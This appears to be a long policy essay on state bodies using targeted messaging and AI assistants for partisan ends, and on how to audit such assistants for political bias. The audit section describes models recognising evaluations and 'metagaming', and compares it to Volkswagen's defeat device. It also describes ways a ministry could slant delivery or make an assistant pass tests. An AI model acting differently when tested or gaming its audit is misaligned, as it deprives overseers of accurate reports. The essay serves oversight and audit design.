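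Rules against partisan advocacy would not have helped noyb. The advertisements promoted a bill, with no party, candidate or popular vote involved, and many legal systems let a government do that. noyb succeeded under data protection law because nobody had to decide whether the posts were information or advocacy. The Commission broke the law when it chose its audience, and would have done so even if the posts had been neutral.

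### Hungary's vaccine list

Hungary's government emailed people about an election campaign using data they had given the state to get a service. In December 2020 it opened a website where people could register for a COVID-19 vaccine and agree to further contact. In 2021 nearly all its emails to this list were about vaccination. *Trapped in a Web* (Human Rights Watch, 2022) shows that, from January 2022, three months before a general election, the government wrote to the list about other subjects, such as tax cuts and pensions, and then about the campaign itself. About 6.5 million voters were on the list.

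Other public bodies also sent messages. The tax authority sent a letter signed by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán to families who had applied for a tax benefit. The letter said that family benefits had been cut in the "Gyurcsány era", a reference to a former prime minister whose party was now in the opposition alliance, and it echoed a slogan of Orbán's party, Fidesz. Two days before the vote, the Chamber of Agriculture, which farmers and food businesses must join, emailed its members a message from Orbán about the war in Ukraine.

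| Message | What the election authorities and courts decided | What the data protection authority decided |
|---|---|---|
| Email of 24 February saying the opposition wanted to send soldiers to Ukraine | Lawful, then unlawful, then lawful again | No unlawful use of data |
| Email of 28 March telling people how to vote in a referendum | Campaign material, but no violation | No separate decision reported |
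| Tax authority letter | No decision reported | No breach in the one complaint it examined fully |
| Chamber of Agriculture email | Not a campaign tool | A breach of the law and a warning |

Three bodies reviewed the February email in just over two weeks. The National Election Commission considered it ordinary government communication, but on 5 March the Supreme Court found that it violated the parties' equal opportunities. Six days later the Constitutional Court annulled that ruling, holding that citizens had a right to know the government's position on a war in a neighbouring country.

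The data protection authority gave its opinion on the day before the election. It reasoned that people had consented to "subsequent contact", and that the contact did not have to be about vaccines. Human Rights Watch objects that this is too broad to count as a purpose, and EU law requires public bodies to collect data for specific purposes. The objection seems right, because if "subsequent contact" covers an attack on the opposition, it is hard to think of a message it would exclude.

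In its ruling on the referendum email, the Supreme Court reasoned that rival campaigners could reach the same people in other ways. They had no comparable list, so this was true only in that they could have bought advertisements that might have reached those people.

The Hungarian government denied misusing the data and pointed out that people had agreed to receive the newsletter. Human Rights Watch does not claim the messages decided the election. It blames the weak response mainly on election and data authorities that were not independent of the ruling party.

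Hungary also shows that data protection law can miss a problem in a message's text when the choice of recipients is defensible. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to write to families who might qualify for a refund, and a government decree required it to. In the European Commission's campaign, the problem was the choice of recipients rather than the text, so a country needs rules on both.

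### How the British state chooses its audiences

Public bodies in Britain now routinely select audiences for their campaigns. In *Influence government*, Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) analysed 154 public documents, including training material for officials and accounts of past campaigns. In one campaign, the Home Office used purchasing data to find people who had recently bought candles, and played them fire-safety advertisements through their smart speakers. Public bodies also combined their own records, such as fire-service call-outs, with commercial data. The researchers caution that some of the evidence comes from agencies and contractors with an interest in making such campaigns sound effective.

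Collier, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile*, collected 15,325 advertisements by 363 British public bodies from Meta's public records of advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The intended audiences ranged from fewer than 100 people to more than a million.

Meta does not let advertisers select people directly by religion or ethnicity, so public bodies assembled what the researchers call patchwork profiles out of other details:

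- Tower Hamlets, a London council, invited people to an event about hate crime. It selected users interested in subjects such as the Quran and hijab fashion, and excluded those interested in gambling or in American right-wing commentators such as Ann Coulter.
- The intelligence services advertised jobs to people at certain universities and in certain postcodes. Two of those postcodes, taken together, covered a part of Manchester with a large Black population.
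- The housing department encouraged social tenants to complain about poor conditions. It aimed at parents who were out of work and interested in home repairs, apparently on the theory that people who read about repairs may need some.

The first of these looks a lot like the European Commission's list of keywords, but the council may have wanted to keep hostile people away from a meeting about hate crime. An exclusion that looks political is therefore worth questioning but doesn't prove partisanship. The second shows how easily a public body can get around a ban on using sensitive data. The researchers matched the postcodes to census figures on ethnicity, and a government could do much the same for politics with published election results.

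London's police came closest to personalized text by writing different advertisements for different postcode districts, each mentioning concerns that residents had raised in local surveys. People had to plan and write each version, which limited how many there could be, but a language model removes that limit.

Some of the campaigns aimed to present a policy favourably for what the researchers consider an essentially political purpose. However, the campaigns in the published examples targeted people by religion, ethnicity or circumstances, and none of these examples shows the state choosing audiences by how they vote.

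The researchers worry most about who can object. When the Home Office sent out vans telling illegal immigrants to go home, anyone in the street could see them, and many people objected. A targeted advertisement appears only to the people it is aimed at. The researchers say in a University of Edinburgh announcement that this could make it much harder to hold those responsible to account. They could study the advertisements only because Meta had chosen to publish its records. One of them writes in New Lines Magazine's *The UK uses targeted Facebook ads to deter migrants* that using those records takes some skill. No company or government publishes anything similar for a state assistant.

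### Losing the common text

The Hungarian election commission ruled on the February email four days after the government sent it. That was possible because there was only one version of the email. Opposition politicians could read it, quote it in a complaint and be sure the commission was looking at the same words.

Suppose instead that a language model had written a different version for each person on the list. A complainant would have only their own version, and the government could answer, perhaps truthfully, that any false claim in it was a rare mistake. To show a pattern, the complainant would have to find other recipients, and those who received the worst versions may be the least likely to complain.

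Omissions also become harder to judge. A short phone message about the housing benefit has to leave things out. The government might write in one version that the official review found no increase in rents, and in another that the reviewers thought it was too early to be sure. Either version might be acceptable on its own. If undecided voters mostly get the first and committed opponents mostly get the second, the government has misled one group without sending an unacceptable message. A court that required completeness, as Swiss law does, would have to apply the requirement to all the messages together.

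### Losing the author

Even with conventional advertising, outsiders often can't tell who made the decisions. Collier and colleagues could see which categories each British campaign had used, but not whether ministers, communications staff or contractors had picked them. In August 2026, Britain's Ministry of Justice confirmed that it pays influencers to support some campaigns but declined to name them, saying this could harm its commercial interests (Dino 2026, *UK Ministry of Justice confirms use of paid influencers for government campaigns*).

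With automated delivery, sometimes no person decides who sees an ad. An advertiser on Facebook picks some categories and a goal, such as more clicks, and Meta's system then looks for the people most likely to respond. The audience can be quite different from the one the advertiser intended. Collier and colleagues compare choosing the categories to writing a prompt for an AI model.

A state assistant could do the same. Suppose officials tell it to increase applications for the housing benefit, and it tries different ways of raising the subject. It finds that some people respond well and mentions the benefit to them more often. If those people happen to be undecided voters, the result is a political pattern that no one intended, and an investigator looking for a partisan official won't find one.

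The ruling against the European Commission suggests a way round this. Data protection law holds the controller responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The complainant did not have to identify the official who typed "Giorgia Meloni" into a form, and the Commission could not shift the blame to X. A rule on partisan advocacy could likewise make the ministry responsible for whatever its assistant sends, without first settling which individual to punish.

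### Losing the publication date

The Indian order uses the day a personal message arrives as its date, which is workable. This prevents a ministry from avoiding the rules by sending everything on the eve of the election period. The order does not address a system that picks a different day to message each person.

Suppose 200,000 people are eligible for the housing benefit but have not claimed it. Half are persuadable voters, who might support the government, and half are firm opponents, who almost certainly won't. The ministry sends each of them the same neutral reminder, writing to 20,000 people a week for ten weeks. The election is at the end of week five. All the persuadable voters get their reminders before the election, and all the firm opponents get theirs after it.

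Everyone eventually gets the same reminder, but the people whose votes the government might win all hear about the money before polling day, while its firm opponents hear only afterwards. A German court looking for a rise in publicity before the election would see nothing unusual, because the weekly totals stay flat. The reminder is also service information, which pre-election rules generally allow.

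### The same reminder for some people

A government can also send some people no message at all. In another example with the same two groups of 100,000, the neutral reminder reaches 80 per cent of the persuadable voters and 20 per cent of the firm opponents. It explains what the benefit is, who qualifies and how to apply, and does not mention the government, the Civic Party or the election.

Suppose the reminder leads 30 per cent of recipients to claim a benefit they would not otherwise have claimed, and that claiming it wins the government the votes of 5 per cent of persuadable claimants and 1 per cent of claimants who are firm opponents. The table compares this with distributing the same number of reminders evenly.

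| | 80 and 20 per cent | 50 per cent of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to persuadable voters | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Reminders to firm opponents | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| New claims by persuadable voters | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| New claims by firm opponents | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Votes gained by the government | 1,260 | 900 |

The uneven distribution gains the government 360 more votes from the same text and number of messages, which would rarely change a national result. The larger effect is that 9,000 more households among the firm opponents go without the benefit than under an even distribution. If each would have received €140 a month, like the tenant in the earlier example, together they lose €1.26 million a month because of how they are likely to vote.

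Every message would pass even the strictest test of its content, because it contains no factual errors and no praise of the government. Banning personalized text would make no difference, since every recipient gets the same words. Tailoring the wording added little persuasive effect in the British experiments, so a government that wanted an advantage might gain more by choosing who receives the message.

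An assistant could tell only some people about a benefit without using a mailing list. When someone asks about a heating grant, it can add that they may also qualify for the housing benefit, or it can answer only the question. Both replies are correct and helpful. Someone who was never told about the benefit is unlikely to complain, because they don't know that others were.

The government would need some idea of who is persuadable, and it could plausibly get one. Human Rights Watch cites Hungarian news reports that Fidesz keeps a database labelling voters as supporters, opponents or uncertain. The organisation could not check what the database contains or whether state records feed into it, and Fidesz describes it as a lawful register of sympathisers. More crudely, the government could send more reminders to marginal districts.

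The single leaflet also forced governments to be consistent. A government defending the benefit had to use words that both tenants and landlords would read. With separate messages, it can tell tenants that the benefit protects them from high rents and tell landlords that it helps tenants keep paying those rents. Both statements are true, but neither group sees the argument made to the other, which might make it suspicious.

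### An unlawful order is still unlawful

A lawyer could fairly reply that none of this requires new law. If a minister 40 years ago had told clerks to post benefit reminders only to people who might vote for the government, that would have been an abuse of office, even though each letter was neutral. Giving that instruction to a contractor or writing it into a system prompt is the same abuse. The Hatch Act applies whatever equipment a federal employee uses, and the Irish limit on public money in referendums applies whether the money buys leaflets or computing time.

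The three cases support this reply. The Indian commission applied a code written for rallies and newspaper advertisements to WhatsApp without difficulty. The European Commission could not escape responsibility by leaving delivery to a platform. In Hungary, the messages had a fixed text, a signature and a clear date, so the traditional assumptions all held, but the complainants lost most of their cases. Independent authorities would have helped them much more than a new rule about technology.

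The reply is right about a deliberate order. If an official chose the 80 and 20 per cent, the law in many countries already forbids it, and the difficulty is proving it. But several rules depend on the form of the message, and personal messages undermine those rules.

| Rule | What happens when messages are personal | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on wording, such as a ban on naming parties | Still stops crude advocacy, but misses a neutral message sent to one side | The texts, which are no longer enough |
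| Exemption for information that a citizen requested | Can cover almost everything an assistant writes | A record of what the person asked and what the assistant added |
| Ban on publicity before an election | Survives if it counts the day of delivery, but usually exempts service information | Delivery dates for each group |
| Ban on acting for a partisan purpose | Survives when someone gave an order | Instructions, selection criteria and officials' correspondence |
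| Ban on public money for one side | Survives, whatever the wording | Contracts, staff time and a count of who received what |
| Test of the likely effect on voters | Survives, and can cover a pattern that no one intended | Totals for each group of voters |
| Ban on using political data | Survives when political data, or details that stand in for them, decide who gets a message | The data and exclusions behind the selection |

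The rules that survive no longer depend mainly on the message. A judge could decide *McKenna* or *McCrystal* with a leaflet or booklet and some invoices. The judge would also need the selection criteria and delivery totals to decide the case of the 80 and 20 per cent. The ministry holds both, so a citizen who has only a screenshot of a polite reminder has no case.

The selection criteria are probably the best evidence of a deliberate scheme, because someone has to tell the system what to look for. A field called "likely to switch vote" would be very hard to explain, so a careful official would use something less obvious, such as postcode and age. An investigator would then have to ask why a reminder about rent should depend on those details, and whether the ministry had considered writing to everyone eligible.

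### When nobody gave an order

Purpose and spending rules are much weaker against an imbalance that nobody planned, and one can arise in many ways. The persuadable voters may be younger and more likely to have given the ministry an email address. Firm opponents may have opted out of government messages. One woman interviewed by Human Rights Watch had blocked direct marketing and other communications from the Hungarian government for years before they resumed through the vaccine list. Or a system told to increase applications may have learned to favour the people who respond.

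In these cases no one has acted for a partisan reason at first, but that can change once officials learn of the imbalance. If they see in April that reminders are reaching 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, and they run the same campaign again in May, they have chosen the result. German law is stricter, since its test does not require intent.

A ministry can avoid finding out whether it has selected people by their politics if it never checks. It may even have a legitimate reason not to check, because comparing persuadable voters with firm opponents would require knowing people's political opinions, and data protection law generally forbids it to collect them without explicit consent. The law that stopped the European Commission from selecting people by their politics could also stop a well-meaning ministry from checking whether it has done so by accident.

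Public election results offer a partial solution that doesn't require knowing how any individual votes. Suppose persuadable voters make up 60 per cent of the eligible people in one district and 40 per cent in another, and firm opponents make up the rest. The uneven campaign would reach 56 per cent of eligible people in the first district and 44 per cent in the second. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 12, but anyone with delivery totals by district could still see it. The comparison would have to allow for other differences between districts, such as age and internet use, or a gap they caused could look political.

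A survey would be more direct. An independent body could ask eligible people, with their consent, which party they support and whether they received the reminder. Fifty people from each group would be plenty to detect an imbalance as large as 80 to 20. A good chance of detecting an imbalance of 55 to 45 would require about 400 from each group, and more if people had forgotten whether they received a reminder.

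## How to measure whether a state assistant takes sides

An assistant can favour the government through what it writes, whom it reaches and how it changes people's opinions. An audit has to examine answers, delivery and effects separately, because a problem in one may not show up in the others. For example, reading a neutral reminder would not reveal that a ministry had sent it mostly to persuadable voters. Researchers already use most of the necessary methods elsewhere, but no published audit appears to have applied all of them to a real state assistant.

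| Part | Established methods | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Mirror-image questions, repeated runs, AI graders checked against people | Raters from rival parties, a checklist of omissions, tests that include the assistant's documents and user data |
| Delivery | Comparing contact rates between groups, adding noise to protect privacy | Applying both to a ministry's messages, by district and likely politics |
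| Effects | Randomized experiments, equivalence tests | Running them on a live state assistant, with a limit that parliament has set |

### Writing and scoring matched questions

In a matched-question test, an auditor asks a system pairs of mirror-image political questions and compares how it treats each side. The auditor might ask the housing ministry's assistant "How has the new benefit helped tenants?" and "How has the new benefit let tenants down?" Other pairs should swap the parties, for instance by asking for the drawbacks of the government's benefit and then of the Civic Party's tax credit. The topics should come from every party's programme, since a ministry choosing its own might leave out awkward ones.

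The auditor then asks each pair as several kinds of user, such as a tenant, a landlord, a pensioner and someone who mentions having voted for the opposition. The auditor also needs to repeat each question, because a language model can answer it differently every time. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports that GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts, and the Democratic version in one of ten. At those rates, someone who tried each version once would have a 34 per cent chance of seeing no difference.

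With 20 issues, two opposing questions on each, 12 user profiles and ten repetitions, the auditor would collect 4,800 answers. Software can do that quickly, and people can read a random sample. They would score four things:

- Stance, from −2 (clearly favours the opposition) to +2 (clearly favours the government).
- Omissions, using a list of relevant findings that the auditor draws up from official documents before seeing any answers. For the housing benefit, the list would include the review's finding on rents, its warning that it was too early to be sure, and the rival tax credit.
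- Accuracy, claim by claim.
- Refusals, including polite replies that never get to the question.

The two answers in a pair don't have to be equally favourable if the evidence on the auditor's list mostly supports one side.

People tend to judge political text by whom it helps, so the raters should come from several parties. They should not know which system wrote an answer or which result the ministry would prefer. The auditor can also replace party names with letters, though raters will often guess which party is meant. A finding of slant is hard to dismiss when raters from rival parties agree on it. If they split along party lines, the auditor should publish the split, because an average would hide it.

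### How AI companies test their own models

The best-documented matched-question test comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. An AI grader judges whether the model engaged with both requests in similar depth (even-handedness), whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

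Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46 per cent of its answers. Even-handedness here largely means being equally willing to help either side. That is a reasonable standard for a private writing tool, but a state assistant would also score well if it wrote equally good campaign speeches for every party, which a ministry should not do at all.

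Newer Claude models have scored higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave Opus 4.7 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 96 per cent in April. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 later reported 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain in even-handedness came from fairer treatment of requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to convince the user, which people don't often ask a benefits office for. In October, the company reported 99 per cent for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot, which could not find the number of pairs or the margin of error for that run.

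If the 1,350 pairs are spread evenly over 150 topics, each topic has nine, so a model could fail every pair on housing and still score 99.3 per cent. An auditor should therefore report the score for the worst topic as well as the average, since a ministry has most reason to slant answers about its own policy.

The score also covers a different product from the one a citizen would use. A ministry would build on Claude through its API, and Anthropic notes that API customers may configure Claude to reflect their own values, as long as they follow the company's usage policy.

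In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company asked about each of 100 topics in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, counting five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying that view;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
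- covering one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing without a good reason.

Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones had the strongest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models, the worst of which averaged 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so an auditor using this scale could not reasonably require a score of zero.

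The OpenAI design would help detect an assistant that gives angrier answers to angry tenants. But it leaves out web search, because search involves separate systems for choosing sources. A state assistant depends on such a system, so an audit has to test the model together with the documents it retrieves. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer version of the test.

### Which questions matter most

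OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, reported that 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics. If ChatGPT's share were similar, the rate of bias among political responses could be 17 times as high, or up to 0.17 per cent. That is still low, but a ministry could make any assistant look less biased by including answers to non-political questions, such as those about passport photos.

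Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent of the conversations it sampled. An audit made up of such questions would miss most of what people ask. The share of conversations about elections or voting also changes quickly. It was about 0.51 per cent in the sample but more than 5 per cent on Election Day. People were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests.

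An auditor should weight the average by how often people currently ask each question, and test rare but important questions separately. Anthropic's paired test gives every pair the same weight, which the company lists as a limitation.

### Mistakes by AI graders

Both companies use AI graders because people could not read thousands of answers after every update. In the Claude test, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time.

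The graders' agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If two graders each failed 5 per cent of pairs at random, they would still agree on about 90 per cent of them. Graders may also agree because models trained on similar text make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one seemed helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request. A grader that makes this mistake could miss the kind of polite refusal that America.gov gave to questions about grocery prices.

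Subtle persuasion is also hard to detect. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) compared automatic detectors of propaganda techniques with three human experts. The detectors agreed well with the experts on loaded language and moderately on name-calling and appeals to fear. They agreed so poorly on attempts to cast doubt that the researchers dropped that category. These detectors would probably not flag the electoral answer to the tenant, because it contains no loaded language.

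A grader's instructions can influence its verdicts too. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Tweets that used persuasion techniques averaged 2.1 when the models played a typical social media user, 2.4 for a left-leaning user and 3.4 for a right-leaning one. Endorsing a tweet is different from grading an answer, but auditors should still publish their grading instructions and try more than one version.

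Auditors can correct for some of an AI grader's errors by having people check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the grader flags 7 per cent of answers as slanted, and the human check shows that it catches 80 per cent of slanted answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of fair ones. The true rate is then about (7 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2.7 per cent. Medical researchers use the same correction for imperfect tests. Auditors should calculate it separately for favourable and critical questions, because a grader with more false alarms on one side would make the assistant appear to have a political gap that it does not have.

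### How certain is a gap in refusals?

Suppose the assistant refuses 20 of 400 questions that are favourable to the government (5 per cent) and 60 of 400 critical ones (15 per cent). The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between repeated audits, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 6 to 14 points, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the gap.

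This calculation treats the questions as independent, which they may not be. Suppose each set of 400 consists of 40 topics in ten wordings, and an assistant that treats one wording of a topic unevenly tends to treat the others the same way. If the gaps for two wordings of a topic have a correlation of 0.5, the interval widens and runs from 0.4 to 19.6 points. Adding a new topic therefore narrows the interval more than adding another wording of an old one. Small tests have wide intervals even without this problem. The Stochastic Parrot's AI judges rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs, and the intervals fell between 82 and 100 per cent.

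### Comparing who was eligible with who was contacted

Because questioning the assistant cannot show whom the ministry left out of a mailing, the auditor needs to know how many people in each district were eligible, how many the ministry contacted, and when it contacted them. The auditor can then check whether the contact rate rises with the governing party's share of the vote at the last election, and whether the ministry contacted the party's strongholds first.

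Such a pattern can have an innocent cause. For instance, the ministry may have email addresses for 70 per cent of eligible people in one district and 50 per cent in another. The ministry should probably still post letters to those it cannot email, but the auditor should not accuse it of choosing which voters to reach.

To separate the two cases, the auditor could apply the ministry's written rule for choosing recipients to the list of eligible people and compare the result with the actual mailing. If the rule includes a random draw, the auditor could repeat the draw 1,000 times. If only three draws produce a political gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely cause. The rule itself may also favour one side, so the auditor should compare the people it selects with everyone who was eligible.

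Districts are a crude measure of people's politics because each contains supporters of every party. The auditor could estimate individuals' likely politics from their age, neighbourhood and other details, but that would produce a list of probable opposition voters, which a government should not have. It would be safer for a separate statistics office to hold the estimates and the contact list, release only totals, and delete the estimates afterwards.

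Even totals can reveal private information about individuals. If a village has three eligible residents and the table shows that all three received a message about a benefit for poor tenants, their neighbours learn something private about them. Statistics offices deal with this by merging small groups or adding random noise. Differential privacy, the formal version of adding noise, adds enough that including or removing any one person barely changes the published figures. At a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.5), the noise typically changes a count by about three people. In a district with 1,000 eligible people, this changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points, far too little to hide a 12-point gap between districts.

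The auditor should count what happens inside conversations in the same way. When people who ask about a heating grant also appear to qualify for the housing benefit, the assistant should mention that benefit about as often in opposition districts as in government ones. These measures are still a proposal, although each calculation is routine.

### Testing the effect on opinion

An auditor can measure persuasion with a randomized experiment. Comparing the assistant's users with everyone else would not work, because the two groups differ in too many ways. The auditor recruits consenting people who have a real question about the housing benefit, then randomly sends half to the assistant and half to a plain official page with the same information. Both groups rate the policy and say how they would vote, right afterwards and again some weeks later.

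A plain page about the benefit is a better comparison here than the unrelated chat that Hewitt and colleagues gave their control group. Tenants who learn that the benefit pays €140 a month may like it more whether they learn this from a page or from the assistant. The difference between the groups then shows what the assistant adds. Rival parties should first agree that the page is fair, because the comparison would not reveal a slant that the page and the assistant shared.

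Participants should use the assistant as they normally would. Hewitt and colleagues encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and the conversations lasted ten minutes on average, longer than most tenants would spend. The auditor should count people in the group they were assigned to even if they give up halfway, because those who lose patience with a government website may differ politically from those who don't.

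Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. In the same experiment, individual ratings of the American policy proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale, counting increases and decreases alike. Some of that change is people answering slightly differently the second time. If an assistant made the government's supporters more supportive and its opponents more hostile, the average effect could be zero, so the auditor should examine these groups separately.

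AI models could simulate the voters at much lower cost. But Anthropic cautions in the Mythos 5.1 system card that success at persuading simulated users does not necessarily carry over to real people. Simulations may help an auditor choose which topics to test, but they can't replace the experiment.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a ministry runs this experiment and finds no statistically significant difference, the data are compatible with no effect but may also be compatible with a large one. That result alone would not justify announcing that the assistant is neutral.

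A ministry could make a biased assistant look neutral by keeping its study small. Suppose the assistant raises support for the benefit by three points on a 0–100 scale. The standard deviation of opinions, which measures how widely they vary, is 20 points, and each group has 100 people. The standard error of the difference is then 20 × √(2 ÷ 100), or 2.8 points, and the study would miss the effect about four times in five.

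Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between the effects of six models on any of 12 topics. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the study could have missed fairly large differences.

### Deriving an equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor sets a limit in advance and starts by assuming that the assistant shifts opinion by at least that much. The assistant passes only if the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

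Call the limit m, the measured difference between the groups D, the standard deviation s and the number of people in each group n. The standard error of D is SE = s × √(2 ÷ n). With a 5 per cent error rate for each direction, the assistant passes if

D + 1.645 × SE < m and D − 1.645 × SE > −m.

In other words, the whole 90 per cent interval around D must lie between −m and m.

The auditor also wants a truly neutral assistant to have a good chance of passing. If the true difference is zero, D will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80 per cent of the time. For the assistant to pass in all those cases, the limit must be at least 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.927 standard errors from zero. Setting m = 2.927 × s × √(2 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

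n = 2 × (2.927 × s ÷ m)².

With a standard deviation of 20 points and a limit of 1 point, each group needs about 6,850 people. The table shows how that number changes when the standard deviation, 5 per cent error and 80 per cent power (the chance of passing) stay the same.

| Limit (points) | True difference (points) | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1,710 |
| 1 | 0 | 6,850 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19,800 |
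| 0.5 | 0 | 27,400 |

Halving the limit quadruples the number of people the audit needs. Measuring opinions beforehand lowers that number, because the auditor can then adjust for differences that existed before anyone used the assistant. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed in each group falls from 6,850 to about 2,470. Without this adjustment, two groups need 13,700 people, which is less than a fifth of the number in the largest British persuasion study.

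A result can also be statistically significant but still within the limit. With 50,000 people in each group and a measured difference of 0.4 points, the 90 per cent interval would run from 0.2 to 0.6. The assistant would almost certainly be moving opinion, but by less than the one point allowed.

### How an audit can be defeated

An assistant may behave better when someone is testing it. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions while they ran. A ministry could similarly have its assistant recognise an audit and change its behaviour if the auditor's questions all came from one address, arrived in bursts or used the same polished wording.

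A model may also recognise a test even if no official planned for it to. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as finding that the model could often tell evaluations from real use, even when it did not say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, and warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

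The best defence is to make tests look like ordinary use. Volunteers could ask their own questions from their own phones and send the answers to the auditor, who would compare them with the answers to formal test questions. If the assistant mentions the housing review's warning in 80 per cent of test answers but only 30 per cent of its answers to similar questions from volunteers, the test results don't reliably show what citizens see.

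Publishing all the questions also makes an audit easier to game, because a developer can train the model on them. Anthropic released its whole dataset, which lets others check the method. A state audit could publish its method and old questions but keep a fresh set secret until after each test.

A neutral system prompt is welcome, but an auditor also cannot treat it as proof that the assistant's answers are neutral. Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a system prompt telling it not to produce propaganda, then asked it for some. Their detector classed 99 per cent of the results as propaganda.

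Updates can make an audit out of date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT users received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while users of the company's coding agent kept the July version under the same name. One name can also cover two different models. In a security test of Claude Fable 5.1, safety filters passed 23 per cent of runs to an older model, according to Anthropic's system card. Those filters dealt with hacking and biology, but a state assistant could route political questions in the same way.

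Engler and Metaxa (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for asking AI systems the same wide range of questions every day or week and keeping the answers, because researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot told people in the past. A weekly test on a random day has only a two in seven chance of catching a change that lasts two days, which is about how long America.gov's refusals lasted.

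The ministry could also publish a daily digital fingerprint of its system prompt, settings and document collection, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The code would not reveal the files' contents, but an auditor who later saw the files could confirm that they were the ones in use that day.

Answers that depend on a user's history are probably the hardest to check. Tests that open a new account for each question, as ITS Rio's did in Brazil, cannot show what the assistant writes to someone whose earlier chats revealed their politics. Anthropic's paired test covers only one reply to one short request. Longer conversations can give worse results. In Anthropic's tests of election misuse, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67 per cent of single harmful requests, but responded appropriately in only 90 per cent of longer conversations, which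 were also designed to wear down its resistance.

An auditor could build pairs of test accounts with the same incomes, rents and past questions, but with one user who has mentioned supporting the government and another who has mentioned supporting the Civic Party. After a few weeks, both would ask about the housing benefit, and the auditor would compare the answers. Consenting citizens could also ask the same question from their own account and from a blank one. These checks would still miss some combinations of user details, because no auditor can recreate every user's history.

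### Who sets the limit

The formula gives the number of people needed for a given limit, but it doesn't determine how much influence a state assistant should have. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Companies also define neutrality under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its test as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

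Parliament should set the limit on how many votes the assistant may shift, preferably with the support of opposition parties and before anyone has seen the results. If the ministry set it, it would be judging its own conduct, and an auditor or AI company has no mandate to make that decision. The governing party may want a loose limit because it expects to benefit from the assistant. The opposition may want one so tight that no assistant could pass, which would deprive tenants of a useful service.

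The limit on how far the assistant may shift vote choice should depend on how many people use it. At 70 per cent turnout, a shift of one percentage point could win the government 7,000 votes if a million voters use the assistant, and 28,000 if four million do.

Parliament must also choose limits for gaps in refusals and contact rates, and decide whether a shift against the government counts as much as one in its favour. If only shifts towards the government matter, the auditor needs one of the two tests, and about 4,950 people in each group instead of 6,850. Testing in only that direction would fit a rule meant to restrain incumbents, but it would let an assistant campaign for the opposition at public expense.

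## Who could audit a state assistant, and with what powers

Somebody has to check that ministries respect the limits parliament sets. Few governments let an outsider review even their ordinary advertisements before the public sees them. The Canadian province of Ontario has done so since 2006, but its government later weakened the review by changing the test that advertisements must pass.

### Ontario's review before publication

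Under the Government of Ontario's *Government Advertising Act, 2004*, ministries must send paid advertisements to the Auditor General, who audits public spending for the legislature. The auditor's office usually checks an early version and then the finished one. The ministry can't run the advertisement without approval, and the auditor's decision is final. If the office doesn't reply within five business days, the ministry may treat the advertisement as approved.

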